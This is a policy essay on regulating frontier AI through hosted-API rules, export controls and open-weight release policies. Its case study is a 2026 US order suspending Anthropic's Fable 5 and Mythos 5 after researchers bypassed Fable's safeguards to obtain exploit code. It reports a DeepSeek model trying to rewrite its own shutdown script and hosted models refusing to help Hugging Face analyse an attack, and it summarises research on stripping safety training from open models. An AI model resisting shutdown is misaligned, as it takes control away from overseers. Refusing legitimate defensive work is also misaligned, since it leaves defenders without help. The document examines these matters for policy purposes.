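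Hogue-Spears expects China to extend the filing when its companies build models as capable as Mythos. Providers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, file again after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools, and accept conditions on who may use the model. He argues that this would need new standards but no new legal theory. China already has a non-binding framework, issued in September 2025, that grades AI systems by intelligence and scale of use and lists loss of control as a risk.

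The extension would add a capability threshold to a Chinese system that companies already know. But unless the government also changed Article 2, a developer would face the new tests only when it wanted to serve the Chinese public. It could use the same model in its own laboratory for a year beforehand without filing anything. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 have a different trigger and would not require those tests either.

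## Writing rules for API and enterprise access

A rule on hosted access can cover a company that sells its strongest model only to other businesses, which a rule on public launches cannot. It can require the provider to identify customers, monitor what they do, limit some abilities to vetted users and suspend access when something goes wrong.

### Four duties and when they take effect

**Customer identification** takes effect before the first request. It deters people who can't give a believable identity, and it gives investigators a name if an attack happens later. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect "Know Your Customer" information, much as banks do. Licence conditions for advanced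 chips going to China, published in the Federal Register, also require the recipient to screen remote users.

Identification is harder with an API because the customer is often a company whose staff or users write the requests. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, arranged to give 50,000 employees in 56 countries access to Claude. Anthropic can verify Tata's identity without knowing who those employees are. A rule should therefore specify whether the provider must identify only the company that signs the contract or also the people who use the model through it, and whether the customer may check those people's identities itself. Neither version would stop someone who steals a legitimate customer's key.

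**Monitoring** happens while someone is using the model. Many providers run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those but also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A rule requiring providers to close an account after one blocked request would mostly punish innocent customers.

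To catch an attack spread over many requests, like the 2025 espionage campaign, the provider also has to keep those requests for comparison. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model, although this had "real costs" with customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A legal duty to look for patterns across requests would have to override contracts that promise no retention, at least for the strongest models.

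**Vetted access** also takes effect before use, but the provider considers the customer's intended use as well as their identity. A hospital's security team might get a version that searches for software flaws, while everyone else gets one that refuses. This keeps a dangerous ability away from most attackers even when the classifiers fail, but it does little against an approved user who turns malicious or has poor security.

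**Suspension** takes effect after something has gone wrong. The provider can block one kind of request, send it to a weaker model, close an account or withdraw the whole model. Withdrawing the whole model is the easiest to order and the most disruptive for everyone else, as the US government and Anthropic found in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A capability test run without safeguards would give both the same score, so regulators could treat them differently only by taking the channel or the safeguards into account.

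Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026).

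Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public explanation of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

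Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. The company argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

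Anthropic's later tests supported its technical point. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim fairly easily.

The case for the order depends more on what officials could have known that evening. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice because it lets the government stop the danger first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This argument has some force, since Fable 5 ran on the same model as Mythos 5 and a broader bypass could have given ordinary users some of the strongest hacking abilities available. But testers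 had not found one, and a fear of criminals using the bypass doesn't explain why the order allowed access for Americans. Nationality was a poor proxy for danger here, as restricting access by nationality would have excluded Anthropic's foreign safety researchers while leaving American criminals with access.

Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff.
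- **30 June:** he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The remedy was far narrower than the order, which suggests that a regulator with the power to suspend a model should be able to demand a specific fix by a deadline before withdrawing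 the whole model.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. But the requirement applies only to exports, and it isn't clear that a provider exports anything when its hosted model answers a question.

Exporting an item ordinarily means sending or taking it out of the country. When someone in Paris uses a model hosted in Virginia, the server sends only the model's answer abroad, and the weights stay in Virginia.

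When a foreign student in Boston asks a model a question, even the answer may stay in the United States. To control that access as an export, the government would need the rule on **deemed exports**, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, giving an Indian engineer in California the designs for a controlled chip could require the same licence as sending them to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

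The word "release" causes most of the difficulty. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS explained in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to technology is necessarily a release. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. A licence requirement is much easier to defend for an Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights.

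BIS had also treated cloud services differently for years. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions:

- In 2009 BIS decided that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer uses its computers to create controlled technology and send it abroad.
- In 2011 it concluded that such a provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data.
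- In 2014 it found that letting people use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of that software.

The 2014 opinion helped online software companies grow without treating each customer's visit as a possible export. It is the closest precedent for a chatbot or an API. But the opinions are specific to their facts, and BIS wrote them before anyone could rent a service that could break into a company's network.

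The government could answer that access to enough of Fable's replies may transfer part of the technology itself, through distillation. Lutnick's letter did not make this argument, but Harvard Law Review expected the department to use it, and Anthropic had itself accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way.

The essay responds by comparing models with ordinary programs. A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and converts it into object code, which a computer runs. Skilled engineers can recover some of the source code from object code, but export rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The possibility of extracting technology has therefore not been enough to count as a release. Distillation also seems a weak reason to ban every foreign user, since someone who asks ten questions a day learns almost nothing about how to build a copy.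 A limit on bulk querying would address the problem more directly.

Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the controlled item is the model's answer. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's explanation of how to build a controlled cyberweapon might qualify. The table compares this theory with the other two.

| What the licence would control | Who would need one | Main difficulty |
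|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them directly | Could keep out researchers needed to fix the model |
| Particular answers | Users who receive information about controlled items | The order named two models and no particular answers |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Users receive a service and never obtain the model |

A further problem was that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses connected to certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked on 18 June whether the department had followed the consultation process that this power requires, whether it had tested competing models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the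 order lifted.

### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export rules. Legion also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

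Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers at Spencer Fane. The court therefore didn't decide whether answering a prompt is an export, and the government could still send a similar letter to another provider.

Congress could settle much of the question with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. In March it was in the Senate Banking Committee. In mid-November, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) still reported only that the House had passed it.

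The bill would let the Commerce Department control "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips, but the wording is broad enough to cover a hosted model if the model is itself a controlled item.

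The bill text printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers any "foreign person" and names no countries, although Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter, told the House that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. A Canadian hospital using an American model could need a licence if the department wrote its regulations that broadly. Under the bill, the department must keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but doesn't need their approval.

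If the bill had been law in June, the government would have had a much better account of what Anthropic was exporting, but Anthropic still couldn't have checked its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises that AI companies now have to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. A legislature that wants restrictions by nationality should give providers time to build those controls, or every such order will again shut out the country's own citizens.

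In November, without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued a rule to stop companies from avoiding chip export restrictions by using data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to Tang. The rule concerns people who rent computing power, for example to train their own models. Someone who only sends questions to a hosted model needs no chips, so the legal doubt about Fable remains.

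### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could apparently let a customer in Brazil use a restricted model on servers in China without an export licence, but it might need one to install the same model in a Brazilian data centre.

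The trigger in the Chinese draft is much easier to apply than the one in Washington's order, because a company knows where it has installed its model but may not know a user's nationality. The draft also protects against theft and copying abroad, because the weights of a restricted model would leave the country only with permission. It would not stop a foreign criminal from using the model through an API. Washington's order was aimed at such users, although it also covered hundreds of millions of others.

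Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the proposed list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Who gets restricted access

Under an ordinary enterprise contract, a business gets an API key by accepting the terms and paying. Access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing is restricted to partners that Anthropic trusts to use the model's hacking skills for defence, such as finding flaws in their own software before criminals do. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, a general model, to vetted partners.

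The companies originally chose the members of these programmes. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use the latest models. One source expected future releases to need explicit government approval for each partner. Another linked this to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies.

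A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that testing and meetings were "voluntary". That may be formally true, but the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June listed the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, so the government chose the users in at least one clear case.

Restricted access improves safety by giving defenders time. If a bank can use a model to find and repair flaws in its systems for three months before criminals get anything comparable, the model's later release will do less damage. This benefit shrinks as rival developers catch up. On 17 July, just over two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched the performance of Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the new model "concerning" and warned that other countries "won't play by our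 rules".

Every defender left off the list loses that time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of both models in June had weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. The list that followed favoured large American companies and government agencies. A small hospital or the volunteers who maintain widely used free software may need the model more, but they are less likely to know whom to ask for access.

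Whoever writes the list can also reward friends. Anthropic could favour its largest customers, and a cloud company in Glasswing could gain an advantage over rivals outside it. A government has less commercial interest and knows more about foreign spies, but it can punish critics. That worry is plausible in Anthropic's case. The company was already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting when the June order came, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills.

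None of this proves that politics motivated the order, but outsiders cannot rule that out when the process has no published standards. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Reddie argues that no provider can make a model impossible to misuse, so a rule that treats any successful bypass as grounds for withdrawal would leave no useful models on the market.

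Regulators need a way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic is developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that has four criteria: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion because eight other models could do the same thing. But the companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores, so a regulator should set the score that justifies suspension and have someone other than those companies do the scoring.

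The first criterion also needs care. If ten models can all help attack a power grid, a bypass in any one of them adds little to what attackers already have, yet all ten are dangerous. A regulator should be able to act against the whole group, which would also make it harder to single out one company. A law could combine these protections as follows:

> The regulator may order a provider to block a dangerous use of a covered model. The order must describe the use and the evidence, and must apply equally to other models that allow it. The regulator may suspend the whole model only if the provider cannot block the use within [number] hours. A suspension ends after [number] days unless an independent panel renews it. If only approved users may have access, the approving body must publish its criteria, decide each application within [number] days and give reasons for a refusal. An applicant may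 appeal to the panel.

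## Writing rules for open-weight release

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch both off within hours because they ran only on servers it could control. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, his letter three days later would have changed very little, because thousands of people might already have had copies they could pass on. Unlike a mistaken delay, a regulator's mistaken decision to permit an open-weight release can't be reversed.

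This difference favours caution, but delay also has a price. A developer can learn more about a model by hosting it for a while before publishing the weights. Suppose that the wait lasts m months and costs the public B a month in lost benefits. The model has a dangerous ability with probability p, hosted use reveals it with probability q, and publishing the weights would then cause harm H. The wait is worthwhile if:

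p × q × H > m × B

With a 1 percent chance of a dangerous ability, a 50 percent chance of discovering it and a possible harm of $10 billion, the expected benefit of waiting is $50 million. A three-month delay would be worthwhile if it cost less than about $17 million a month. Nobody knows these figures well, and the calculation overstates the benefit if a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

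### What a rule can attach to

A rule can apply to the developer's decision to publish, the website that hosts the file, the cloud company whose computers run the model, or the person who uses it.

| Where the rule applies | What it can require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to publish | Tests, notice or approval before release | Foreign developers may ignore it |
| Hosting site | Checks before listing, removal of files | Copies circulate elsewhere |
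| Cloud company | Identifying customers, refusing to run certain models | Small models don't need a cloud |
| User | Compliance with criminal law and licence terms | Usually takes effect after the harm |

Only the rule on publication can keep a dangerous model out of circulation altogether. The other rules can make misuse harder, especially for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. Holding it in memory would take at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people would have to rent them from a cloud provider. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on an ordinary laptop, where rules on cloud providers would not apply.

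### The EU's exemption and its limits

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the publisher. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a developer that uploads a model to an online repository is the provider, even if another company runs the repository. Making the model available for download in the Union for the first time counts as placing it on the market, just as opening an API does.

Providers of open models are then exempt from some duties. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, in which Article 53 still exempts these providers from keeping technical documentation for regulators and preparing information for companies that build on the model. Under Article 54(6), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, foreign providers of open models don't have to appoint a representative in the Union. All providers of open models still need a copyright policy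 and a public summary of their training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model file under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and must also publish information about its architecture and use. A research-only licence would not qualify, nor would one that requires large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission allows narrow safety terms, such as a ban on uses that would seriously endanger the public, and checks on who is downloading the model, provided they don't discriminate unfairly. A developer can also sell optional support or premium features without losing the exemption.

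The exemption does not apply when a model poses systemic risk. The provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model, including testing the model against attack, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt such a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider also cannot contest the classification by citing present or planned safeguards. This is sensible for open weights, because a later user may remove the safeguards.

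The Act therefore combines an exemption based on the channel with a capability trigger that cancels it. This works well for most models. A university that publishes a small language model avoids paperwork, while a company that publishes one of the world's strongest has to test it first. Incident reporting fits less well, because a provider that can't see how people use its model will learn of most incidents from victims or the news.

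The rules also leave a gap for people who modify open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original. For an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold would be about 10^25. Undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat cost roughly $200. That would rent a single A100 chip for about a week, enough for some 2 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/50,000 of the threshold. The people most likely to make an open model dangerous will almost never become providers, so the original developer has to anticipate what they might do.

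### American rules and open models

The US framework of August 2026 covers only closed models and, according to Axios, states that it does not restrict open models after their release. An American company could therefore publish the weights of a model with exceptional hacking skills without the voluntary review that officials would expect if the company offered the same model only through an API.

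One defence of the exclusion is that the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models were never going to join a voluntary review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy makes this point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He describes limits on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing. But that doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that officials feared an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

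Officials have instead considered acting further along the distribution chain. One proposed executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from access without a licence. According to an essay in Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

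Liability for hosts would mainly affect businesses that want a legitimate supplier. A bank would probably stop using a Chinese model if no American cloud company would run it, but a ransomware gang could download it from a server abroad. The proposal makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws in the models businesses use than against criminals.

Early versions of California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, required developers to be able to shut their models down. Developers of open models objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's machines, so legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. SB 53, which replaced the bill, has no shutdown duty. The governor has since proposed an emergency shutdown power, which would need the same limit for developers of covered models to safely publish their weights.

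New York's original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could meet that standard for a hosted model partly by monitoring and repairing it after launch, but for open weights it would have had to predict every later modification. When legislators adopted California's wording in 2026, they replaced the prohibition with duties to publish and report. This made the law easier for open developers to comply with but removed New York's power to stop a release.

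### Which safeguards survive publication

A test before release has to estimate what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it and able to retrain it. OpenAI attempted this before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open and closed models.

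Even these versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level the company classes as "High" capability in either field. In biology, gpt-oss may have slightly raised the best performance available from open models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish.

The design is a good model for regulators. Few attackers could match OpenAI's own staff at improving an OpenAI model, so the result is more informative than that of an ordinary test with the safeguards on. Its weakness is that OpenAI set the danger level, ran the tests and wanted to release the model. The result also applies only to the tools and training methods of 2025. Better ones may since have made gpt-oss more capable, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model.

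Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text that could help someone create a biological threat. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times what models protected by earlier methods could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

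But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. So filtering works best against a user who doesn't know what to look for, and less well against an expert who can find the information and supply it. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in the training data.

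Filtering is probably harder to apply to hacking, because the same understanding of software lets a model repair a flaw or exploit it. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. A regulator should ask for evidence that the ability is gone, because a model that only refuses to use it could easily be made to do so.

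Developers can also add safeguards after the main training that are meant to resist removal, but researchers have found these hard to evaluate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined several published defences and found that they could appear much more durable than they were. Small changes to a test sometimes reversed its result. A law that accepted "tamper-resistant safeguards" as grounds for release would need tests by people who did not help build them, and should treat passing one test as weak evidence.

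A model can behave very differently without its provider's filters. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of cases with the filters on and 40 percent without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

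### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models affects how long a publication rule can keep an ability scarce. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were on average about three months behind on its general capabilities index. The UK government's AI institute later found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 largely matched Fable 5 within six weeks of Fable's release.

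These figures measure different things. A general index can show open models close behind closed ones while a larger gap remains in hacking or biology. All of the figures start from the date a closed model became available, so they leave out the time its developer was already using it internally. An average gap is also of little use for predicting the next one, because a single company can close it immediately by publishing its model's weights.

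Even so, a few months is a short time for lawmakers. If open models are five months behind, a regulator that needs a year to assess a dangerous ability will finish seven months after the ability can be downloaded. A rule can shorten this lag by setting the tests in advance and starting them when the first closed model shows the ability, rather than when an open one does. As with restricted access, the delay before open models catch up does little good unless defenders use it to prepare.

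### The marginal-risk test

The usual standard for judging a release is marginal risk, the extra danger it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
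3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Under the test, a model that can explain how a virus spreads adds almost no risk if any library has the same explanation, and banning it would lose its benefits without improving safety. But the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Open weights can add risk even if they provide the same ability as a hosted model, because the hosted provider could notice an attack and close the account. A fair comparison is with what an attacker can get from the hosted model while its safeguards are on.

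Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose that each of ten successive open models raises the chance of a successful attack by 2 percent compared with the one before:

1.02^10 ≈ 1.22

Every release passes a test that allows increases of up to 5 percent, but together the releases raise the risk by 22 percent. A regulator can avoid this by comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, and moving the date only after deciding that society has adapted. But a developer might then have to hold back a model that adds nothing to what its competitors have already published.

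### The case for publishing and against it

Open models help people who can't or shouldn't depend on a few companies. Users can protect private data by running the models locally, and researchers can examine the weights for faults that a company might not want to disclose. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. It also disputes the claim that open models slow progress by discouraging investment in new ones.

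The most interesting argument for open release is that it can help defenders, since the usual worry is that it helps attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, reported that hosted American models refused to help it analyse an attack, so it used an open model instead. A filter that looks for attack code can't easily distinguish a victim who submits it from an attacker. Vetted access could solve this for a company approved before the attack, but one already under attack may not have time to apply.

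The June shutdown is another point in favour of openness. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost it in an evening because of a dispute they had no part in. A government or provider can't cut off access to a downloaded model. But this protects criminals as well as honest businesses, and after the weights are published, no rule can cut off only the criminals.

This makes the size of the possible harm decisive. Society can absorb some more fraud or ordinary hacking, learn from the attacks and improve its defences, so wider access may be worth the risk. But the first successful misuse of a model that could help a beginner start a pandemic might kill millions. No benefit to competition or privacy would outweigh that, and defenders with the same model couldn't vaccinate everyone in time. It is reasonable to allow the open release of most models and still prohibit it for a very small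 number.

### Export controls and free speech

Governments have limited power to enforce such a prohibition. American export rules generally exclude technology and software that someone has already published. The Biden administration kept this exclusion in January 2025 when it introduced controls on the weights of advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises those controls for leaving out most open development. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. China's draft export controls also exempt technology that open-source releases have already made public.

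Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model's weights, the obvious chokepoint is before publication, when a single company has the file. Requiring a licence at that point would amount to banning publication, because a developer can't put a file on the open internet and keep foreigners from downloading it. Identity checks could restrict downloads, but according to an essay in Just Security, they would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home.

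An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to publish. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes how widely people around the world have adopted Chinese open models, with substantial support from the Chinese government. If the United States alone prohibited publication, its companies would lose users to Chinese ones, and the danger would barely fall. A ban could work better if the United States and China both applied it to the same few capabilities. They have some reason to agree, since a pandemic or a criminal attack on banks would harm both.

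In the United States, the First Amendment may also limit the rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that an encryption program's source code was protected speech and that the government's licensing system for it was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court held in 2001 that code is speech but that the government can regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses.

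Programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads a trillion weights that way, which weakens the case for protecting them as speech. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a model trained to express political views might look more like a book. A rule aimed at a specific function, such as breaking into a network, would have a better chance in court than one aimed at the opinions a model gives.

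Drafters can borrow safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period and, if it wanted to stop the film, to go to court and prove its case. The judge then had to rule promptly. These conditions would be useful even if weights turn out not to be speech, because they prevent a regulator from blocking a release by not answering.

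### DeepSeek's release policy

A company can restrict its own releases without these legal difficulties. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy, which sets out when it will withhold weights. The policy treats hosted service and open release as separate channels, so approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the document in detail.

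DeepSeek assesses each model in four fields: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the distribution channel reduce the risk enough. They place the model in one of three tiers for each field, so they don't overlook one dangerous skill in an otherwise average model.

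| Tier | Ability in the field | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, mitigations, tests without external filters and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a documented safety margin |

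The further analysis compares the model with "red lines", levels of danger that it must not reach. The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by the setting in which people use the model, the likely attacker and the help the model provides. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes protections that still work after release and considers publishing them in stages.

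DeepSeek's policy sets a capability threshold for a single channel, and in some respects it improves on existing law. The US framework exempts open models, while DeepSeek's policy is strictest for open-weight release, after which a strong model cannot be withdrawn. The EU applies much the same duties to both channels once a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek also records both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which could reveal a series of small increases.

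The tiers are still weak because they depend on what other companies release. If a competitor releases a model that can design dangerous pathogens, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls into L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment. A company that follows the policy exactly could therefore release increasingly dangerous models, as long as competitors released stronger ones first. Applying the red lines to every tier would fix this.

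Outsiders also can't check much of the process. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of its strongest models. The committee has at least seven members from management, legal, safety, product and other teams. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that it invites outside experts only when it considers this necessary. DeepSeek keeps its evaluation and release teams separate, but both work for a company that gains from publishing popular models. Each release will at least come with a statement of the risks assessed and the reasons for publishing.

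It isn't certain that the policy still stands. 观察者网 found on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, a day after it appeared, and gave no explanation. A company can drop a voluntary policy that easily, so legislators who like its approach would have to put it into law. They could use wording like this:

> A developer must notify the regulator at least [number] days before publishing the weights of a covered model. The notice must report tests of [listed abilities] run without external safeguards and after a skilled team has tried to increase those abilities. The developer may publish when the period ends unless a court orders otherwise. To obtain an order, the regulator must show that publication would add substantially to the risk that existed on [date], counting the effect of other models published since then.

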